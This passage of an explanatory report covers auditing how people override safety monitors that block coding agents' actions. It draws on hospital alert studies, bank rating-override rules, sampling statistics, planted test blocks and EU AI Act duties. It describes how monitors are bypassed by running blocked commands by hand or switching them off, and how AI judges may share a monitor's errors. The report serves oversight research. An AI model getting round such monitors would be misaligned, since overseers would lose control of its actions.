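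Eight of the 11 alerts had been steady over the six months. The researchers showed these eight to a panel of more than 30 specialists, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, who suggested why people overrode them. The alert with the most overrides prompted staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99 per cent of the time. According to the panel, it fired when a physician started the process before the pharmacist had finished their part.

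Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. Four of the eight alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply delete them. These explanations came from a quick group review, and the researchers did not check individual overrides against patients' charts.

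The other three alerts had risen sharply. One of them, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, jumped in April 2023, and most of its overrides came from one hospital site. The panel didn't know this alert, so the researchers set up two smaller groups to investigate. Technical specialists checked its triggers and found no error in the logic and no change to the software.

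The second group, which included operational managers and clinicians from the site, found the likely causes outside the software. The Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert had started as a tool for infection-control staff, but a later redesign made it interrupt bedside nurses, who felt this surveillance was not their job. Many nurses at the site were new, and its patients and infection rules were more complicated than elsewhere.

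Al Wahsh and colleagues compared two ways of searching the records. In one, they ranked alerts by their overrides and looked for sudden changes. In the other, they first sorted the records by hospital setting, job role, site and department. Both methods revealed the same trends, but the second also showed where the overrides came from, which helped them decide whom to interview.

The evidence that the masking policy caused the jump is fairly thin. It rests on timing and interviews, and the site was unusual in several other ways. The jump also probably reflects how often the alert appeared more than how readily nurses dismissed it. On average, staff overrode the three rising alerts 95.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the steady ones. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the isolation alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them, but they give no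 figures on whether this helped.

Something similar could easily happen with coding agents if a company moved its code to a new server. A monitor might start blocking routine uploads because it didn't recognise the destination. Overrides would jump, although nobody had changed the monitor and its logic had no error. A record of the monitor's version and settings would rule out a software change, and asking the developers would probably explain the jump.

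### What people write when asked for a reason

Asking approvers why they overrode a block often won't reveal the cause, because many will not give a useful answer. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.23 million overrides at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The menu entry was "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7 per cent of cases and "physician approved override", which also gives no reason, in just over 43 per cent.

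Physicians could also type a reason, but they did so for only 0.3 per cent of overrides. Of those entries, 68 per cent were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so only about one override in 1,000 came with readable text.

Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and considered 79.5 per cent appropriate, so the physicians were not necessarily careless about patients. Weighting each type of alert by its share of all overrides raises the figure to about 87 per cent, though the most common type contributed only 37 cases to the sample.

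The physicians also had many alerts to answer. Each inpatient order triggered more than three alerts on average. A physician who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin could get several duplicate-drug alerts for one prescription. Few people would write a thoughtful explanation for each alert.

Free text can be very useful when people are annoyed enough to complain. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, after a student happened to notice that some override comments sounded frustrated. Of the 282 rules that had triggered an alert, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of those 120 and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved, together more than a quarter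 of the 282.

One broken rule warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. A typical comment was "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The alert fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected the logic, the rule's alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule, which drew the comment "you are stupid", recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the software listed carvedilol in a different drug class.

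The share of a rule's alerts that drew a comment did not help identify faulty rules. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by this measure, only eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A trained text classifier did only slightly better, with 17.

The word list might work less well elsewhere, because the researchers built it from the same comments. They also counted a rule as broken if it had misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. Still, complaints can expose a rule that has been wrong from the start, which a search for sudden changes would miss. Partners HealthCare now sends a daily email of all new comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted.

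A menu can also be informative if its options describe real reasons. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors had to accept the alert, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to measure the patient's blood pressure again.

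The 98 typed comments in that study pointed to several different problems. Some doctors wrote that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug, and others wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure. One asked the hospital to eliminate an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". But doctors answered 14.6 per cent of alerts with "remind me next visit", the only way to dismiss an alert without giving a reason. Samal and colleagues think some doctors may have used it as a workaround.

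Some doctors who overrode this alert apparently still followed its recommendation by ordering the treatment separately, which a record of the override alone would not show. Doctors who received the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendations 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent in the group that did not see them.

For a coding agent, a short menu could ask why the person overrode the block, with an optional box for details. The options "I asked for exactly this", "the monitor lacked a fact", "I can undo this" and "I can't wait" would point to different causes. A person in a hurry may pick the first option every time, so an auditor should compare some of the answers with the rest of the record. For hospital medicine cabinets, Jung and colleagues describe a proposal to tie override access to the reason the patient needs the drug. Administrators could then see why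 nurses were overriding and fix any technical cause.

Someone also has to read the reasons. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that many reasons described the alert as inaccurate. Other reasons left the matter to another person, even though other users often couldn't see them. If a developer overrides a block with the note "security will check this", the note is useless unless someone in security receives it.

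### How banks track overrides

Banks use statistical models to grade how likely borrowers are to default, and credit officers can override the grades. An officer may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a company has just lost its main customer. The officer may also just want the loan to go ahead.

The Basel Framework is an international standard for bank regulation, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It requires banks that use their own rating models to identify who approves overrides and to track separately how the overridden ratings perform. Banks must also monitor cases where staff excluded a variable or altered an input, since either can change a rating as effectively as an override. The equivalent for coding agents would be loosening a rule so that the block never occurs.

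The framework also requires that whoever approves a rating not benefit directly from the loan. Overrides of coding agents usually lack this separation, because the developer who overrides a block is normally the person who wants the task finished.

Banks still have to decide how many overrides are too many. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, argues that whether 10 or 40 per cent counts as a "high" rate depends on how well the model separates borrowers who will default from those who won't. Tasche groups a model's grades into "safe" and "risky" and estimates what share of borrowers the model would put in the wrong group. If officers override a larger share of ratings than that, either the model has a correctable flaw or some of the overrides are unnecessary.

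People can stay within this limit and still override the wrong cases, as with the ideal override rate for agent actions. Tasche therefore adds that ratings should separate good borrowers from bad ones at least as well after overrides as before. A single default after an officer raises a rating proves little, since it may be bad luck.

The direction of overrides and the reasons given for them can also reveal a weak model. If officers mostly lower the grades, the model may be underestimating risk. If they keep citing the same fact, the model may need it as an input. *Rating Override*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), lists a change in a variable missing from the model as one possible reason for an override. It also calls for limits on how far and how often staff can change a rating.

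A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) describes a subtler pattern, in which borrowers default less often than the model predicted but more often than the officers' override grades implied. In such a case, the officers were right to disagree with the model but adjusted the grades too much. The EBA answered that banks should take overrides into account when they match their estimates to long-run default rates. Banks should also analyse how changes to the model or the override policy affect the number and size of overrides.

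US supervisors' current guidance is much less specific. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, listening to the people who use the model, and adjusting or rebuilding it if it stops performing as expected. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI, agentic AI and simple rule-based software, so it would not apply to a policy engine or to a monitor built on a language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from another US bank regulator, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

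Banks have a big advantage over companies that supervise agents, because a bank eventually learns whether the borrower defaulted on any loan it made, even if nobody overrode the rating. When an approver leaves an agent's action blocked, the action never runs, so there is no outcome to show whether the block was correct. Even after an override, some damage takes months to appear.

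## How can an auditor estimate how many correct blocks were overridden?

An auditor of agent overrides has to ask people whether blocks were correct, unlike a bank, which can wait to see whether a borrower defaults. A random sample of blocks is enough for a usable estimate, but it has to include upheld blocks, meaning those the approver left in place. A sample of overrides alone, as in most of the hospital studies, couldn't show what share of the correct blocks people overrode.

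### Choosing the blocks

The auditor first writes down which blocks count. As with the override rate, these are only the blocks that a person saw and could have lifted. The auditor should separately count blocks that stayed in place only because an approval request expired. AWS advises companies to put a time limit on approval requests, after which they go to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default. If that default leaves the block in place, the log will show the block as upheld even though nobody decided to uphold it.

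The auditor has to merge retries of the same action before drawing the sample, because an action with four log entries would otherwise be four times as likely to be drawn as an action with one. For example, if an agent asks four times to delete the same shared branches and the user refuses three times before agreeing, that counts as one block, which the user overrode. A later request to delete only the local copies is a different action and counts as a new case.

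The auditor then draws one random sample from the overridden blocks and another from the upheld ones. Asking the team for examples would bias the sample, since people remember the blocks that led to an argument or an outage. Even careful studies can have selection bias. When Anthropic compared real sessions in manual and auto mode, it used only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. That protects privacy, but people who opt out may well work on more sensitive code. If some kinds of action are rare and very dangerous, such as sending out passwords, the auditor can judge every block of those actions and sample the rest.

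### Judging without knowing the decision

Two reviewers should independently judge whether each block was correct. They should see the user's request, the exact action and the state of the files or servers at the time, with the transcript cut off at the moment of the block. They should not see the approver's identity or decision, or what happened afterwards. The auditor should shuffle the overridden and upheld blocks together before the review. Most hospital studies could not hide the override decision this way, because their reviewers saw only overrides.

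It helps to ask the reviewers two separate questions, whether the action should have run and whether the approver could have known if it should. If a routine-looking command ran a script that deleted customer data, the block was correct, but the approver may have had no way to tell. Reviewers will sometimes need to know what the user meant. The auditor can ask the user within a day or two, using the same wording for users who lifted the block and users who left it in place. The answer is useful but not decisive, because someone who approved a deletion has a reason to say they wanted it.

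How often reviewers agree seems to depend a good deal on what they have to decide. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two people judged 216 agent runs against criteria written for each case and agreed on 210. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged more broadly whether an agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries, and agreed on 128 of 160 runs. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) gave three people the same rules and asked at which of an agent's 56 actions someone should have stepped in. The three people picked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists.

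These studies used different agents and tasks, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. It would still help for an auditor to write specific criteria for each kind of action, such as "deleting a shared branch is acceptable only if the user named it or created it". Otherwise reviewers may apply their own tolerance for risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a "pragmatic" AI persona called 87 of 125 agent actions safe, and a "cautious" one called 45 safe. That gap doesn't measure how much people disagree, but human reviewers with different attitudes could easily diverge in the same way.

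The auditor should report agreement as a percentage and as kappa, the measure that the hospital studies used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90 per cent of blocks, and each calls 32.5 per cent of them correct. They would agree on about 56 per cent by chance (both saying "correct" for 10.6 per cent and both saying "mistaken" for 45.6 per cent), so kappa is 0.77. If each called only 15 per cent of the blocks correct, the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.61.

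Some blocks can't be clearly judged correct or incorrect. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three people label each sample of an agent's behaviour, and all three agreed on whether the action was safe in 70 of 84 cases. But the study had dropped eight samples, four of them because the scenario contained no clear user request. Dropping such samples makes sense for a benchmark, but an auditor needs to keep them, because vague requests are one of the main reasons monitors block actions that users turn out to want. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, is a better example for auditors. It let two experts flag a case as ambiguous and had a third settle the uncertain ones. If the third reviewer can't decide either, the auditor should record the case as "can't tell".

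AI models could judge far more blocks than people can. In *LPS-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict as the two reviewers on 202 of the 210 runs where the reviewers agreed with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 did so on 109 of 128. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it evaluates. This is a particular concern here because the monitor is often a language model too. A judge that made the same errors as the monitor would call many mistaken blocks correct, and approvers who rightly overrode them would look reckless.

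Reid and colleagues also suggest testing human reviewers by asking them to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and measuring their accuracy and speed. A reviewer who can't follow what the agent did is unlikely to judge the block well.

Nobody should look at outcomes until the judgments are complete. For overridden blocks, the auditor can check for restored backups, reversed changes, replaced passwords and incident reports over a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. For upheld blocks, the auditor needs to find out how much delay the block caused and whether somebody ran the command by hand. Researchers often don't check outcomes. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 hospital studies, and only five of them looked at injuries from medicines.

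The auditor also needs to rate outcomes by severity, because a simple count gives a deleted scratch file the same weight as a leaked password. Anthropic's severity scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Damage such as deleting rows from a production database rated a 7.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, 1,000 blocks remain after merging, and approvers overrode 400 of them. The auditor samples 100 overridden and 100 upheld blocks.

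| Invented figures | Overridden | Upheld | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocks | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Blocks sampled | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct blocks in the sample | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Estimated correct blocks | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Estimated mistaken blocks | 340 | 300 | 640 |

Approvers therefore overrode about 60 of 360 correct blocks, or 17 per cent. They also left about 300 of 640 mistaken blocks in place, so this team may be losing a lot of time to false alarms. An auditor could not have found either problem from the 40 per cent override rate alone.

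The estimate depends heavily on the sample of upheld blocks. If only 10 of those 100 blocks had been correct instead of 50, there would have been about 60 correct blocks among all the upheld ones. Approvers would then have overridden 60 of 120 correct blocks, or half, even though the sample of overrides was the same.

All of these are estimates from samples. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that fit a sample reasonably well. For a share p found in n cases, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

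[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

For 15 correct blocks in a sample of 100 overrides, this gives a range of about 9 to 23 per cent, or 37 to 93 harmful overrides among the 400. Allowing for the uncertainty in both samples, the share of correct blocks that approvers overrode could be about 11 to 25 per cent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the override sample, which contained only 15 correct blocks. Judging all 400 overrides would narrow the range to about 14 to 20 per cent, but would require 300 more reviews.

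The ranges are almost useless for small samples. If a developer overrides 8 of 10 blocks, the true rate could be from 49 to 94 per cent. A fall to 5 in 10 the next month would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Blocks that stop the work and reach a person are so rare in products like Codex that many teams would have only a handful each month and would have to pool data across several months or teams.

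The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose the reviewers recognise every correct block but also judge 5 per cent of the mistaken ones to be correct. The 15 overridden blocks they judged correct would then include four or five mistaken ones, and the best estimate of the share of correct blocks that approvers overrode would fall from 17 to 13 per cent.

Undecided cases also widen the range. If reviewers answered "can't tell" for another 10 blocks in each sample, the estimate could be anywhere from 14 to 25 per cent before allowing for chance. The estimate also misses bypasses. If developers ran the blocked command by hand after 30 of the 300 correct blocks they seemed to uphold, then 90 of the 360 actions that should not have run (25 per cent) still ran.

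### Planted test blocks

An auditor can avoid some of these disputes by planting blocks for which the right decision is already known. The approver sees a notice that the monitor has blocked a dangerous action, such as deleting a production database, and can override the block as usual. The action is a harmless stand-in and never runs. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used similar stand-ins, but in ordinary approval prompts instead of blocks.

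If approvers override 9 of 60 planted blocks, the rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 26 per cent. An auditor would need around 200 planted blocks to narrow that to about five percentage points either way. Even if nobody overrode any of the 60, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent. These intervals assume that the overrides are independent. If 12 developers saw five blocks each and two of them overrode nearly every one, the nine overrides would mostly reflect those two people's behaviour.

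The stand-in must also have no harmful effect on the agent's behaviour. Claude Code can prompt an agent to retry after an override, so a careless test could lead a working agent to believe that its user wants the production database deleted. The test software has to intercept the approval before it reaches the agent.

A realistic test fits the task in hand, uses the monitor's normal wording and arrives about as often as real blocks do. The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a team gets 60 real blocks in three months, of which 10 are correct. Adding 60 planted blocks, all for dangerous actions, would raise the share of correct blocks from 17 per cent to 58 per cent (70 of 120). Approvers would then have good reason to take blocks more seriously. That might be welcome, but the test would make them look more careful than they were before it.

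Staff should know that tests happen, though not when. Discovering a secret test could badly damage their trust. Each test should be explained as soon as it ends, or a developer may spend hours investigating a deletion the agent never attempted.

Those explanations teach people what tests look like. If approvers override 3 per cent of planted blocks but 17 per cent of the real correct blocks in the audit, they may have learned to spot the tests, or the planted actions may have been more obviously dangerous than the real ones. Changing the examples often and having someone outside the team write them would each help. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, it withheld a second set of attacks from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them.

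If all the planted actions were dangerous, someone who refused everything would get a perfect score, as in Anthropic's experiment. The auditor could also block a few harmless actions on purpose to see whether approvers lift the blocks, but each block wastes somebody's time.

### How an audit can go wrong

Knowing how things turned out makes a danger seem more obvious than it was. If reviewers learn that an approved command took down a website, they will probably judge the block correct and the approver careless, even if the command looked routine at the time. Likewise, a reckless deletion looks fine when a backup happens to exist. Hiding outcomes from reviewers prevents much of this, but those at a small company may remember the outage anyway. Reviewers from another team would be better for those cases.

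Setting a target for the override rate can do more damage. Suppose a manager wants the rate in the invented example to be under 20 per cent. Developers could run 250 of the 400 blocked commands by hand, which would lower the rate from 40 to 15 per cent even though the same commands ran. They could also switch the monitor off, leaving no blocks to count. An auditor who reports an override figure should therefore also report how much work people do with the monitor off.

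A target that rewards approvers for disagreeing with the monitor is no better, because they could easily meet it by lifting correct blocks. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often human supervisors correct an AI system, how long they spend on reviews and whether they have the authority to decide freely. But it adds that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and that someone must also read individual cases.

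Using the audit to punish individuals would often mean punishing people for bad luck. Suppose the 360 correct blocks fell evenly on 50 equally careful developers, about seven each, and everyone had the same one-in-six chance of overriding each block. About five of the 50 would override three or more of their seven by chance, and anyone ranking the developers would mistake those five for the problem.

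Fear also changes what people record. Developers who expect blame may type a safe-sounding reason, leave mistaken blocks in place or avoid the monitor altogether. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* makes a similar point about formal objections to AI decisions, which people may not file because they fear the consequences.

The transcripts are sensitive because they can show hours of a person's work, including false starts and private remarks. An auditor can replace names with codes, give reviewers only the part of the conversation they need, and agree with staff beforehand that the results will be used to fix rules and screens. An exception for deliberate wrongdoing, such as stealing data, seems fair if the company states it in advance.

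A team that audits itself can improve its figures by ruling awkward blocks ineligible or redrawing the sample. Someone who doesn't report to that team should therefore set the rules before seeing the data and draw the sample directly from the full log. Security staff may tend to defend the monitor's blocks, and developers to call them mistaken. Using one reviewer from each group and a third from elsewhere would partly balance these biases.

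### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, but one that tidies up code branches usually would not. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, under the European Commission's draft guidelines providers can't exempt a system solely because a person oversees it.

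The duties do not apply yet. For uses such as those above, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant start date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26.

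*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. For other systems it doesn't expressly require a record of who overrode a block or why, so a company could perhaps comply and still lack the data for this audit.

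According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing an AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. That last power applies most naturally to rejecting what an agent proposes. It is less clear whether it also covers lifting a monitor's block, and the article doesn't plainly forbid hard blocks.

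The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that companies using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties could apply to the audit too, because an AI system that scores how carefully employees handle blocks might itself count as high-risk under the employment heading.

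Article 26 also requires these companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an audit, since a team with 10 eligible blocks a month would have only 60 in that time.
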